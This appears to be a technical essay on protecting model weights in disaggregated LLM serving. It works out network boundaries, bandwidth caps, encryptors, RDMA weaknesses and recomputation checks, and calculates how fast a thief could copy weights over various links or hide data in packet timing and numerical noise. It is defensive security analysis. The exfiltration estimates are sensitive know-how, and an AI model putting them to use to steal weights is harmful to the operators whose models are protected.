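Suppose a service runs MiniMax-M2.5 on two prefill hosts and two decode hosts with eight GPUs each. It also has a cache store, a router that assigns requests to hosts, and a gateway that faces the internet. The defender wants a full day to respond, even if the thief compresses the weights 8-fold, so the cap is

229 billion bytes / (8 × 86,400 seconds) = 331,000 bytes per second.

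The rates below assume that each prefill host produces KV cache at 60 Gbps and divides it equally among the decode hosts. They also assume that each decode host generates 160 kilobytes of text per second, the generous figure from the earlier example. The rate for control messages is a guess.

| From | To | Traffic | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prefill host | Each decode host | KV caches | 3.75 GB/s |
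| Each prefill host | Store | New cache blocks | 7.5 GB/s |
| Store | Each prefill host | Reused cache blocks | Several GB/s |
| Each prefill host | Router | Block numbers and status | 20 KB/s |
| Each decode host | Router | Answers | 160 KB/s |
| Router | Gateway | Answers | 320 KB/s |

Each prefill host merges with both decode hosts, so all four end up in one group, even though the two prefill hosts have no direct link. The store joins the group because it receives 7.5 gigabytes per second from each prefill host.

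No single link to the router needs more than the cap. But now that the hosts form a group, their links to the router add up to 360 kilobytes per second, which is over the cap, so the router has to join the group too. The block numbers then stay inside the group, and only the answers leave. The answers need 320 kilobytes per second, just below the cap, so the gateway stays outside.

The zone therefore contains six machines, four of which hold weights. Copying the weights out through the gateway link would take 8.3 days, or 25 hours with 8-fold compression.

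The router is inside the boundary only because of a small amount of control traffic. If the prefill hosts sent block numbers directly to the decode hosts, the router could stay outside, and its software would need less scrutiny. When so little traffic places a machine inside, a reviewer should ask whether the operator can change the design.

Some services have no direct link between prefill and decode machines. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) describes a central cache store that prefill machines write to and decode machines read from. Both groups still belong inside the same boundary, because each needs a fast link to the store.

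The opposite mistake is to include only the prefill and decode machines. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes the standard arrangement as a one-way transfer from prefill to decode, with external cache layers as a separate storage tier. A diagram of that arrangement would leave out the cache store, which needs the fastest links in this fleet.

### Sharing the store with a second cluster

Suppose a second cluster of the same size, with its own router and gateway, uses the same store. The store sends reused cache blocks to the second cluster's prefill hosts at several gigabytes per second, so those hosts have to join the zone. The cluster's decode hosts and then its router have to join too, so sharing the store expands the zone from six machines to eleven.

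Each of the two gateway links still needs only 320 kilobytes per second, but together they need 640, almost twice the cap. A thief who could use both could copy the weights in 4.1 days, or in 12 hours with 8-fold compression, which would no longer leave the defender a full day.

The second cluster matters even if it runs a less valuable model, because a thief could pass the first cluster's weights through the store to the second cluster's hosts, which may have more administrators and looser rules.

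Separate stores would restore the original boundary but allow somewhat less cache reuse. Qin and colleagues got their 2.36-fold gain in hit rate by pooling the memory of ten individual servers. Separating the stores of two clusters would probably reduce the hit rate much less, because each cluster would still have a large store.

### Five places to draw the boundary

An operator can place the boundary around a single host, a rack, a serving group, a cluster or a whole building. The boundary has to surround at least the machines that merged, and the operator can choose whether to include more.

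| Boundary | Fast links it cuts | Software and staff inside | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | All KV transfers, expert traffic and cache traffic between servers | One server's software and its administrators | Prohibitive for models that span servers; varies for smaller ones |
| Rack | The same traffic between racks | The rack's switches and usually a local cache store | Some spare capacity and cache reuse |
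| Serving group | Stores and weight transfers shared with other groups | The group's scheduler, its cache software and the staff who update them | Usually small, but groups can't share load or caches freely |
| Cluster | Stores and training links shared with other clusters | Cluster management, storage, monitoring and their staff | Little for serving |
| Building | Links to other sites | Every system in the building and everyone who maintains it | Almost none for serving within one site |

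A boundary around a single server cannot work for DeepSeek's 2025 service, because each decode unit spreads its experts over 18 servers. A boundary around a single rack could contain the same model on newer hardware, where 72 accelerators share direct links. The right boundary can therefore change when the operator replaces the hardware.

Racks and buildings have physical edges that an inspector can walk around, but a serving group may exist only in the scheduler's configuration, with its machines connected to the same switches as machines outside the group. To use the group as a boundary, the operator has to give it separate cables or enforce the separation in the switches, and stop the scheduler from adding machines to it.

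### Why a large zone is weaker

The output a zone needs grows with the number of model copies inside it, but the amount a thief has to steal stays the same. One copy of MiniMax-M2.5 sending out 160 kilobytes per second has a copy time of 17 days. A zone with ten copies must let out 1.6 megabytes per second, which shortens the copy time to 1.7 days, or five hours with 8-fold compression. With 100 copies, the copy time would be four hours even without compression.

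If ten copies of the model share one exit with a single cap, a thief who controls either the exit or a single server that can fill it can use the output allowance meant for all ten. The defender can reduce this risk by giving each server its own share of the exit's capacity. This requires the device at the exit to identify the servers reliably, and it does not help if the thief controls that device.

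With ten separate zones, a thief who controls only one of them would need the full 17 days. But the operator would need ten sets of boundary equipment, each of which someone could misconfigure.

A large zone may also hold several models. The operator has to set the cap on outgoing data high enough for their combined output, and a thief could use that whole allowance to copy the smallest one. If a 2-terabyte model shares a zone with MiniMax-M2.5, the operator should calculate the copy time for both, because a thief could copy MiniMax-M2.5 almost nine times as fast.

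### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, dated March 2026 and posted in May, sets the boundaries of its Weight Enclaves in a similar way. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. Two of these controls determine what goes inside an enclave.

The first, SC-7(10), covers preventing data theft and includes the hardware cap on outgoing data. An operator can stay under the cap by placing systems that exchange large volumes of data inside the enclave, and by processing results there so that less data leaves. For example, the operator could remove a model's reasoning from its answers, combine results, or send out only the high-level plan of an experiment for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

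The second, SC-7(21), covers isolation. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong inside the boundary, such as those used for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings.

The two rules conflict for a cache store. It doesn't need the weights, which would put it outside, but it exchanges large volumes of data with machines that do. If the operator puts it outside, the cap either stops the service or has to be high enough to let the weights out. The required rate therefore has to take priority in such cases.

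Each machine added to an enclave also increases the work of securing it. The draft allows only software that the organization has tested and signed, and bans interactive coding inside the enclave. A cache store or monitoring agent would have to meet the same standard as the inference software. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the physical areas that contain the enclaves. Anyone without the highest of its five staff clearance levels needs an escort.

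The draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility, so the boundary can be no larger than a building. An operator could have enclaves at several sites, but the draft forbids direct network links between them. This would rule out Moonshot and Tsinghua's design, which runs prefill in one data center and decode in another.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open both the level of the cap and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The merging procedure gives a minimum size, because if a model's expert traffic connects several racks, its enclave must include all of them. Whether those racks need a locked room or a separate building depends more on who might get physical access.

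### Limits between machines inside the service

The SL5 draft lets data move freely inside an enclave, but Brown and colleagues would cap transfers between the language model's servers and the machines that assemble images and audio. The two approaches can work together because those transfers need very little capacity.

By one set of estimates, a user who receives only text gets 30 kilobytes per day. Adding one image raises this to 1.5 megabytes, and adding half an hour of audio raises it to 30 megabytes. With half an hour of video as well, the total is 1.2 gigabytes, almost 40,000 times the text alone. If the language model sends a written description to a separate image or video generator, the generator can have a fast connection to users without being able to read the language model's weights.

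Brown and colleagues proposed this separation but did not test it. The separation also depends on how the product works. If the protected model generates images or audio itself, the operator has to allow for that output or find a compact form of it to send to a decoder outside the boundary.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype of a bandwidth cap between servers under the supervision of a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They measured 10 kilobytes per second of outgoing traffic during inference. This result supports a slow link between complete copies of a model, but it doesn't show that each server could have its own boundary when several work on the same request. Their main text model, Llama 2 70B, ran on a single server, and without KV caching the servers had no caches to exchange. A busy prefill host for MiniMax-M2.5 needs about 750,000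 times as much outgoing bandwidth as they measured.

The prototype also shows why the diagram should use peak rates. The monitor took a sample every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages. With only one request every two seconds, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, close to the proposed cap of one megabyte per second. A larger service that sent images would exceed the cap.

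Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their cap to prevent large training runs, which need to exchange far more data than a thief needs to send. At one megabyte per second, a thief could copy out the weights of MiniMax-M2.5 in 2.7 days, or in eight hours with 8-fold compression. The defender in the earlier example would need a cap a third as high.

### Running both phases in one server

An operator can also shrink the zone by changing how the service works. If a model fits in one server, the operator can run prefill and decode on different GPUs in that server, so the KV cache doesn't have to move to another machine.

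vLLM's *Next-Level Inference*, a post by AMD and the company Embedded LLM, tests this on a server with eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators. Four ran prefill and four ran decode for Qwen3-235B, with prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The testers sent 100 requests at a rate of eight per second. They counted how many received their first token within a second and later tokens no more than 50 milliseconds apart.

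| Arrangement of the eight accelerators | Requests that met both targets |
|---|---|
| One copy, both phases together | 26 of 100 |
| Two copies, both phases together | 30 of 100 |
| Split, decode pulls the cache | 70 of 100 |
| Split, prefill pushes the cache | 73 of 100 |

The post describes the best result as a 2.5-fold gain, though 73 divided by 30 is about 2.4. The split removed the long pauses between tokens but made users wait longer for the first token, and that wait caused all the remaining failures. The post recommends keeping the phases together when the wait for the first token matters most, or when prompts are short and requests are few. The test ran with prefix caching off, so it doesn't show how the server would perform with a cache store.

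*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports the opposite result. On a single server with a different transfer path, 30 short requests had not finished after more than six minutes, while a server that ran both phases together completed the same load in seconds. Each KV cache had to pass through the server's main memory, and the transfers overwhelmed the system.

AMD's result shows that splitting the phases can help even within a single server if the accelerators exchange caches efficiently. Verma's conclusion that it helps only with several servers and a fast network between them is therefore too broad. An operator who wants to limit the protected zone to one host should test the exact transfer software they plan to use.

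Data sent from one part of a server to another may also travel outside the server. NVIDIA says its direct accelerator links can't carry caches between two Kubernetes pods, the isolated units in which many clusters run software. It recommends RDMA even when both pods are on the same server. Depending on the wiring, the data may go out through one network card, pass through a switch and return through another card. An output limit on the server's cables would then block the transfer, unless the operator puts the switch inside the boundary or keeps the data within the server.

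NVIDIA tells operators on Amazon's cloud network to put prefill and decode on different servers, because transfers within one server don't work properly there. Operators who use that setup can't limit the zone to a single server.

### Running both phases on the same GPUs

The cache doesn't have to move if the same GPUs run both phases. *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) describes such a system, built at AMD. Prefill and decode run at the same time as separate processes that share one copy of the weights and one KV cache. When prefill finishes a prompt, it only has to notify decode. The system can also divide each GPU's computing units between the phases, giving decode as many as it needs to meet its speed target.

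The researchers first measured how splitting the phases between two groups of four MI300X accelerators in one server affected performance. On average, moving the cache reduced throughput by a factor of 1.4 and made the wait for the first token 1.9 times as long. The split also wasted memory, because caches stayed on the decode accelerators for much longer than on the prefill ones.

Running both phases on the same accelerators gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model an average of 1.5 times the throughput it had with the split. Tokens arrived less regularly, with a 95th-percentile delay between tokens about twice as long as with the split, although the split was also processing fewer requests. Masood and colleagues compared their system with an older version of vLLM than the one AMD used in the Qwen3 test, so their system's advantage over the newer version is uncertain.

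*Not All Prefills Are Equal* mentions two other designs that divide a GPU's resources between the phases, DuetServe and Nexus. All three designs remove the fast link that prevents many services from using a host-sized zone. A model that needs several servers still sends expert traffic between them, and adding a shared cache store brings the fast links back.

### Keeping transfers within a rack

When a service needs several servers, the operator can try to keep the machines that handle each request in the same rack. This involves two separate settings, the first of which controls where the software runs. NVIDIA's *Topology Aware Scheduling* describes how to place prefill, decode and routing software in the same rack or block of racks. NVIDIA's *Topology-Aware Scheduling*, a guide to a different product, covers placing a multi-server job within one group of directly linked accelerators.

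The second setting controls which decode machine receives a finished cache. NVIDIA's *Topology-Aware KV Transfer* describes an experimental rule for this in the Dynamo serving software. In "preferred" mode, the router favors decode machines in the same rack or zone but can still choose one elsewhere. In "required" mode, it can choose only machines in the same rack or zone, and the request fails if no suitable one is available.

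Only the required mode is compatible with a boundary at the rack's edge, but it makes capacity harder to plan because zones can't share workers. In NVIDIA's example, 60 prefill and 120 decode workers are divided equally between two zones, so each zone needs its own 30 prefill and 60 decode workers. If one zone runs short of decode workers, its requests wait or fail even if the other zone has spare ones.

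The required mode is still not a security barrier. According to NVIDIA, each worker reads its location from a file and reports it to the router, so an intruder who controls a worker could report a false location. The rule also affects only the router's choice of destination, so it doesn't stop a compromised server from contacting a machine in another rack directly. The operator can use the rule to make the links between racks unnecessary, but still has to remove or cap them.

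Transferring data between nearby machines can make a service faster. In *NetKV*, Ojewale (2026) simulated a cluster of 64 H100s running Llama-3-70B, with request patterns from Mooncake. Machines exchanged data at 100 Gbps within a rack, 50 Gbps within a pod (a group of racks) and 25 Gbps between pods. Choosing decode machines by network distance as well as load and stored caches reduced the average time to first token by up to 21.2% compared with assigning requests to machines in turn, and by up to 17.6% compared with a tuned scheduler that ignored the network. The delay between tokens grew by less than half a millisecond.

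Most of the gain came from a fixed map of which machines are close together. An operator could add such a map without measuring live traffic. But the results come from a simulation in which the scheduler still sent many caches between racks, so they support a router that prefers nearby machines but can make exceptions, rather than a strict boundary.

Ojewale also gives an example where a strict boundary would slow a request down. A decode machine in the same pod has half of a 32K-token prompt's cache, and one in another pod has 90% of it. Fetching the rest takes 2 seconds on the nearer machine, which shares its link with another transfer, and 0.4 seconds on the farther one. A boundary around the pod would rule out the farther machine. Removing that boundary would expose the weights, since even the 25 Gbps link between pods could carry MiniMax-M2.5 in 73 seconds.

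The small fleet from the earlier example could avoid this choice, because its model fits in one server. If each of the four hosts ran both phases and kept reusable caches in its own memory, the procedure would produce four zones. At the same total output, each host would need to send 80 kilobytes per second. A thief who controlled one host would need 33 days to copy the weights, or about four days with 8-fold compression. A thief who controlled all four would need only 8.3 days without compression, as before. The operator would give up the shared store and some freedom to balance load, and would have to maintain four boundaries instead of one.

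## Handling links that must cross the boundary

The merging procedure puts both ends of every fast link inside one boundary. This is difficult when the two ends are in different data centers or when different companies run them. The operator may then want a link that carries gigabytes per second out of a protected site, which an output limit would normally rule out.

### Prefill in another data center

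Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University published such a design, *Prefill-as-a-Service*, in April 2026. They observe that chips suited to prefill and chips suited to decode are often in different places. Their design therefore adds a remote cluster that runs only prefill and sends KV caches over ordinary Ethernet to a local cluster, which can run both phases.

The scheduler sends a prompt to the remote cluster only if the part without a stored cache is longer than a threshold. Long prompts suit a slow link better because they have a lower KV rate. For the model in the case study, one server's rate falls from 3.61 Gbps at 1K tokens to 2.62 Gbps at 128K. The remote servers send the cache layer by layer during prefill, over several TCP connections at once to fill the link.

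The case study uses an internal trillion-parameter model with hybrid attention. The remote cluster has 32 H200s in four servers, the local one has 64 H20s in eight servers, and the link between them carries about 100 Gbps. Prompts average about 27,000 tokens, and every answer is 1,024 tokens long.

The researchers measured prefill times and cache sizes, then put their measurements into a formula for the whole system:

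requests per second = min(R / p, L / (1 − p), D)

Here p is the share of requests that go to the remote cluster. R and L are the prompts per second that the remote and local prefill servers can process, and D is the requests per second the decode servers can handle. The slowest of the three stages sets the limit. A search over possible settings gave three local servers for prefill, five for decode, and a threshold of 19,400 tokens, which sends 49.6% of requests to the remote cluster.

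| Arrangement | Requests per second | Average wait for first token | Wait at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s running both phases | 2.11 | 4.44 s | 9.73 s |
| All prefill on H200s, all decode on H20s | 2.45 | 1.74 s | 3.51 s |
| Only long prompts on H200s | 3.24 | 2.22 s | 3.51 s |

The selective design handles 54% more requests than the 96 H20s, or about 15% more at equal cost, because H200s are more expensive. The link carries 13 Gbps on average. All of these results come from the formula, which assumes that requests arrive evenly and that all long prompts have the same length, so they do not show how a running service would cope with bursts of traffic.

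### Copying the weights over that link

At 3.24 requests per second, the service produces about 3,300 answer tokens per second, or 6.6 kilobytes per second at two bytes per token. Its KV caches amount to 1.6 gigabytes per second, about 245,000 times as much. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up a terabyte.

| What a thief uses | Rate | Copy time | With 8-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
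| Answers | 6.6 KB/s | 4.8 years | 7 months |
| Average KV traffic | 1.6 GB/s | 10 minutes | 77 seconds |
| The whole link | 12.5 GB/s | 80 seconds | 10 seconds |

Any cap low enough to protect the weights would be too low for this link's traffic. A defender who wants a day to respond, even if the thief compresses the weights 8-fold, needs a cap of 1.4 megabytes per second. The average prompt on the remote cluster has about 44,000 tokens, and its cache is roughly 950 megabytes. Sending one cache under the cap would take 11 minutes, but the cluster produces 1.6 caches every second.

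Smaller caches have made this problem more likely. MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 20 times as much KV data per second as this model, so few operators would try to send its caches between cities. Hybrid attention makes the link practical, but the link is still far too fast to keep the weights safe. The researchers expect a data center with 10,000 accelerators to send out about 1.8 terabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in less than five seconds.

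Only traffic from the remote cluster to the local one needs this much capacity. Prompts going the other way take up about 140 kilobytes per second, so the operator could cap what leaves the local cluster. To do this, the operator would have to turn off the design's option to move stored caches between clusters when the link has room. The cap would not protect the model, because the remote cluster holds the same weights and still needs a fast outbound link. The remote cluster is therefore the site that needs the closest attention.

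### Chips from different vendors

Several companies now pair one vendor's chips for prefill with another's for decode. The decode chips often come from Cerebras, whose CS-3 system uses a processor the size of a silicon wafer. Amazon (2026) announced in March that its cloud division, AWS, would run prefill on its Trainium chips and decode on CS-3s in AWS data centers. The two systems would exchange data over EFA, Amazon's fast network for servers. According to Cerebras (2026), the CS-3 keeps all the model's weights on the chip. Trainium also needs the weights, so both vendors' machines hold them.

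In July, AMD (2026) announced a similar arrangement with its own racks in Cerebras's data centers. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that AMD GPUs and CS-3s were serving customers together by November. On gpt-oss-120b, Cerebras measured five times as much output per megawatt from the combination as from CS-3s alone. Anyone can download that OpenAI model, so theft of its weights is no concern. But Amazon also plans to offer its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware. On December 1, NVIDIA announced a version that uses its GB300 racks for prefill and said deployments in customers' data centers had begun.

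These services are easier to protect than Moonshot and Tsinghua's design because an operator can draw one boundary around all their machines. NVIDIA describes its GPUs and the CS-3s as a single interconnected cluster, and Talpade describes a reference design that puts them in one place on one network.

Two companies may have to work inside the same boundary, because Cerebras lets partners connect their own prefill software to its decode software. If each company guarded only its own machines, the fast link would run between two separate boundaries. Both companies' staff, software and update systems therefore have to meet the same rules.

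In NVIDIA's version, operators can also move GPUs between prompt processing and other work as demand changes. When a GPU leaves the service, operators have to erase its copy of the weights and remove its fast connection to the zone before it starts other work. Otherwise, that work must also run inside the boundary.

### Five ways to handle the link

If the two ends have to stay in different places, the operator has five main options and can combine some of them. The rates below are for the case study.

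| Option | What leaves a site | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the link | No caches | The remote chips can't run prefill for the local cluster |
| Join both sites into one zone | 1.6 GB/s of encrypted caches | Both sites need full protection |
| Send the prompt and recompute | Up to 140 KB/s of text | More prefill hardware at the receiving site |
| Store only encrypted caches outside | As much data as before, encrypted | Keys and encryption need separate hardware |
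| Check samples by recomputing them | 1.6 GB/s of caches | Extra computing and a fast automatic cutoff |

### Refusing the link

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between Weight Enclaves at different sites. A transfer too large for an enclave's output limit has to travel on encrypted drives under physical protection.

Drives work for new versions of a model, which an operator can plan for. They can't work for KV caches, because the user is waiting for an answer. In the case study, the caches would also fill about 140 terabytes of drives per day.

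The ban may change. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question because they aren't sure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states. They ask for evidence on this, and for ways to train models across several sites if the ban stays. Their example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange training updates on drives once a day.

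The case study doesn't show how much performance an operator would lose by refusing the link. An operator with H200s in a second data center could run both phases there and divide users between the two sites. The researchers compared their design with 96 H20s and with a simpler split between H200s and H20s, but not with two independent services. The 54% gain could therefore greatly overstate the loss. For an operator who has not yet bought the hardware, the 15% gain at equal cost is probably a better guide.

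### Joining two sites with encryptors

The operator can instead treat both data centers as one weight-holding zone. At each site, a separate device on the cable, called an inline encryptor, encrypts everything sent to the other site, so the line between them carries only ciphertext. If the encryptors connect only to each other and nothing else leaves the zone except the model's answers, the time needed to copy out the weights is again almost five years.

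The SL5 draft requires each connection between facilities to have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Each encryptor must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. But the draft allows these links only for the wider network around the enclaves. Using them to join two sets of machines that hold weights would break its rule against linking enclaves.

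Even on short routes between buildings, the draft requires enclave traffic that leaves the secured area to be encrypted and to run through a protected distribution system, a cable route with physical safeguards against tampering. An operator can't easily protect a line between two cities this way.

Encryption doesn't reduce the volume of data. An intruder who controls a prefill server can send weights instead of caches, and the encryptors will deliver them to the other site. This is harmless only if the other site is equally well protected. The zone now includes both sites' exits and staff, so the weaker site determines how safe the model is.

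If the inference server encrypts traffic in software, an intruder who controls the server can read the keys, turn encryption off or send the data to a different machine. A separate encryptor prevents this if every outgoing cable passes through it, the server can't read or change its keys, and it accepts connections only from its partner. The SL5 draft similarly requires accelerators to keep their keys in a secure component that the host can't access.

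An outside observer can still see the size and timing of encrypted packets. At 1.6 gigabytes per second, the link carries about 1.1 million 1,500-byte packets per second. If a compromised server could signal one bit with each packet, it would leak 135 kilobytes per second, 20 times the rate of the answers, and would take 86 days to leak a terabyte. A real channel might be much slower, but the example shows that packet timing matters on such a busy link. Encryptors can remove most of this signal by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, which uses the same bandwidth even when the service is quiet.

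The operator also has to decide what happens when an encryptor fails. For security, the link should stop rather than continue unencrypted, but then one broken device can interrupt the service. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to provide backups.

### Sending the prompt instead of the cache

The receiving site can avoid the transfer by computing the cache itself from the prompt. A 32K-token prompt is about 65 kilobytes at two bytes per token, while its cache in the case study is 735 megabytes, 11,000 times as large. One server with eight H200s computes the cache in 1.84 seconds.

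The two sites may not need a link to each other. The user's messages and the model's answers already pass through the gateway outside the boundary, so it can send the conversation to either site. If the model also needs its earlier hidden reasoning, a site has to send those tokens, but they take up little space.

For new prompts, recomputing defeats the purpose of a remote prefill cluster, because the local site has to do all the work itself. In the case study, with the full mix of prompts, nine H20 servers can process 2.11 prompts per second and four H200 servers can process 2.45, so one H200 server does the work of about 2.6 H20 servers. The local site, which now has eight H20 servers, would need roughly ten more to replace the four remote H200 servers.

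Recomputing is more practical for caches that already exist, for example when a conversation moves to another site or a site fails. We estimate, by interpolating between the case study's measurements, that an H200 server would take about 3.6 seconds to recompute the 66,700-token context of Yoon and Yu's median coding step. If the server still had the old cache, it would take roughly half a second to process the new tokens. A user might accept the delay once, after a move, but not at every step, so the scheduler should keep each conversation at one site whenever it can.

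Recomputing also means the receiving site doesn't have to trust a cache from elsewhere.

### Keeping encrypted caches outside

An operator may want to keep a large cache store outside the boundary, perhaps on rented disks. The serving machines would encrypt each cache before it leaves and decrypt it when it returns.

*When Shuffling Fails* proposes a scheme for this called VeilKV, which encrypts the stored keys and values and, before the model uses them, checks that nobody has altered them. It ties the private part of a cache to one user, one request and one version of the encryption key. Several users can still share the cache of a public prefix, such as a common system prompt. To test the checks, the researchers changed the owner and other details of stored caches, altered encrypted bytes and cut files short. The checks worked both in vLLM and in a simpler setup. The model also continued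 correctly from caches that the researchers had encrypted and restored.

VeilKV is designed to protect users' data from people who can read the store. An intruder on the inference server is a different problem, because they could write weights to the store as if they were caches. The encrypted weights would be useless without the key, but a typical key is only 32 bytes long and could leave in about five milliseconds, even through an exit capped at 6.6 kilobytes per second. An output limit protects weights because they are large, so it can't protect such a small key.

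The key therefore has to stay in a device that the server can't control. The device would encrypt everything sent to the store and decrypt data only on its way back into the zone. VeilKV runs with the serving software, so an intruder who controls the server could probably use its keys. The store also needs a name and size for each block, and a compromised server could hide data in those names and sizes, so the encrypting device should choose the names and make all blocks the same size.

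Caches that return from the store also need a check. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a simple one for blocks that stay in the serving system's own memory. The software hashes each block when it is complete and again at each reuse. If the hashes differ, it discards the block and runs prefill again. This catches accidental damage, but an intruder who controls an outside store could replace both the block and its hash if the store holds both. The zone therefore has to keep the hashes itself or use a keyed check such as VeilKV's. Either option protects the model's answers from tampering but does not stop weights from leaving.

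### Checking samples by recomputing them

The defender can also let the caches cross and check a random sample. Apart from small numerical differences, a prompt's KV cache depends only on the model and the prompt, so a trusted server with the same weights can recompute a sampled cache and compare it with the one that was sent. If someone has sent weights instead, the comparison will fail.

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check for text, but most of it would carry over. Every prompt goes into a log that nobody can alter, and an isolated server reruns a random selection that an intruder can't predict or influence. Nothing may leave without a matching prompt. This last rule is useful for KV caches even without recomputation, because the length of the prompt determines the size of the cache. A device at the exit could block anything larger, so a thief could not use the 87% of the link that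 is normally idle.

Existing checks in serving software have a different purpose. *KVGuard* (2026) finds memory errors in KV transfers. It checks that data goes into blocks belonging to the right request. The sender also reports how many entries it wrote, so the receiver can detect an incomplete delivery. A server that put weights into the correct blocks would pass these checks, because they don't test whether the contents are a real cache.

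Recomputation has to allow for numerical noise. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

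They developed a compact way to compare a model's internal activations despite this noise. For each token, the method multiplies the activation vector a by a random matrix P, which turns thousands of values into a short fingerprint:

f = P · a

The checking server computes its own fingerprint f′ with the same matrix and measures the distance ‖f − f′‖. Small distances are normal, but a large one means the two servers did different calculations. In tests on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, two tokens could be enough to tell almost perfectly whether a server had secretly reduced the weights to 4 bits. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits is a subtler change, and detecting it took 16 to 20 tokens in the noisiest model. In the hardest case, with different GPUs on the two sides, the fingerprints needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC, an earlier method.

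Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a fingerprint shows only that the model could have produced a state from a given text, not that the model wrote the text. This limitation matters less for a prompt's KV cache, because the model doesn't choose any tokens while computing it.

Two other parts of the method would have to change. In the original design, the server under test computes its own fingerprints, so an intruder with the real model could send a correct fingerprint alongside a false cache. A separate device would have to compute the fingerprint from the data that crosses the link. The matrix would also have to be secret. The researchers tested fingerprints of 2 to 32 values, while activation vectors have thousands, so an intruder who knew the matrix could change most of the vector without changing the fingerprint.

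A larger problem is how much data a thief could hide in the noise. Suppose the check tolerated any change to the last bit of each 16-bit value. A thief could then use a sixteenth of the KV stream, about 100 megabytes per second, and copy the one-terabyte model in less than three hours. Karvonen and colleagues did not measure this capacity. In Rinberg and colleagues' best test on text, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output. The same share of this KV stream would be about 8 megabytes per second, enough to copy the model in 1.4 days, or in about four hours with 8-fold compression. To make copying take a full day even with that compression, the check would have to limit hidden data to about one bit in every 70 values.

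Exact comparison would close this gap. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software can make results identical when the model, the program and the type of chip are all the same. In Moonshot and Tsinghua's design, the remote cluster uses only H200s, so another H200 server could in principle reproduce its caches bit for bit, though the local H20s probably could not. The checking server needs the weights, so it has to be inside the boundary.

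With exact comparison, the defender can calculate how many caches to check. After 8-fold compression, the weights take up 125 gigabytes, enough to fill about 132 average caches. If the defender checks 1% of caches, the thief has a 27% chance of sending all 132 without being caught. At 10%, the chance is about one in a million. Copying more slowly doesn't help the thief, because the same number of altered caches still has to cross. Hiding a little data in each cache increases that number.

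Checking 10% would take less than half of one H200 server's time. At the normal rate of traffic, the check would catch the thief after about nine seconds on average, when roughly 14 of the 125 gigabytes had left. The other 111 gigabytes would be gone about a minute later, before security staff could react, so a failed check has to cut the link automatically.

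## Enforcing the boundary and testing it

The merging procedure gives an operator a list of machines and a cap. The operator then has to enforce both with equipment that an intruder on those machines can't reconfigure.

### Why a server's own firewall isn't enough

RDMA transfers bypass the server's operating system and, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out, all its security features, including any firewall. Even during setup, the Linux kernel gets little information about a connection. It records that a program has created one but passes the command to the network card without interpreting it, according to *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Beluga* (2025) describes cache stores in which the GPU sends commands to the card, so the server's main processor takes no part in the transfer.

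Kubernetes network policies have the same gap. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kubernetes setup on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. The policies govern only ordinary IP traffic, and by default all containers on a server share access to its RDMA devices.

Engineers can add checks to the library that programs use to set up RDMA. Wang and colleagues did this to stop one program from exhausting a shared network card's resources. Without the checks, a program that opened 100 connections cut another program's throughput from 91.5 to 3.3 Gbps. With them, the loss was less than 0.1%. But a malicious program can skip the checks because they run inside it, so Wang and colleagues don't consider their system a security boundary. A firewall has a similar weakness, even for traffic it can inspect,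 because an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off.

### What research on RDMA security has found

RDMA comes from supercomputing, where the machines on a network usually trust one another. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that anyone with a memory region's access key and address can read or write it without further authentication, and warns that a leaked key could allow fast, unnoticed data theft.

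In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) examined these protections systematically and found them insufficient against attackers both inside the network and on the connected machines. In a talk on the work, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight possible mitigations.

The *ReDMArk* tool could insert forged packets into RDMA connections over Ethernet. The tool in *NeVerMore* (2022) also worked on InfiniBand and from an ordinary user account. *NeVerMore* used it against NVMe-oF, a protocol for reaching flash drives over a network, so the problem also affects storage.

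Researchers have proposed several fixes. In sRDMA, by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, network cards authenticate and encrypt each message with a secret key. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) notes that processors on the card do this work instead of the server's own processor. In Bedrock, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, programs register their connections and the network switch forwards packets only between registered parties, according to *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025). Taranov also recommends that applications authenticate each other themselves.

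These repairs stop impostors and eavesdroppers, but a thief who controls a prefill server doesn't need to forge anything, because that server already has valid connections to the decode machines. In designing an output limit, the research is mainly a reason to assume that an intruder on one machine can read the memory of every other machine on the fabric, and so to put the whole fabric inside the boundary.

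Xing and Hsu note that RDMA systems can't produce audit trails, and *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* raises the same problem. The defender therefore can't tell from server logs which data moved, and has to count traffic at the switches.
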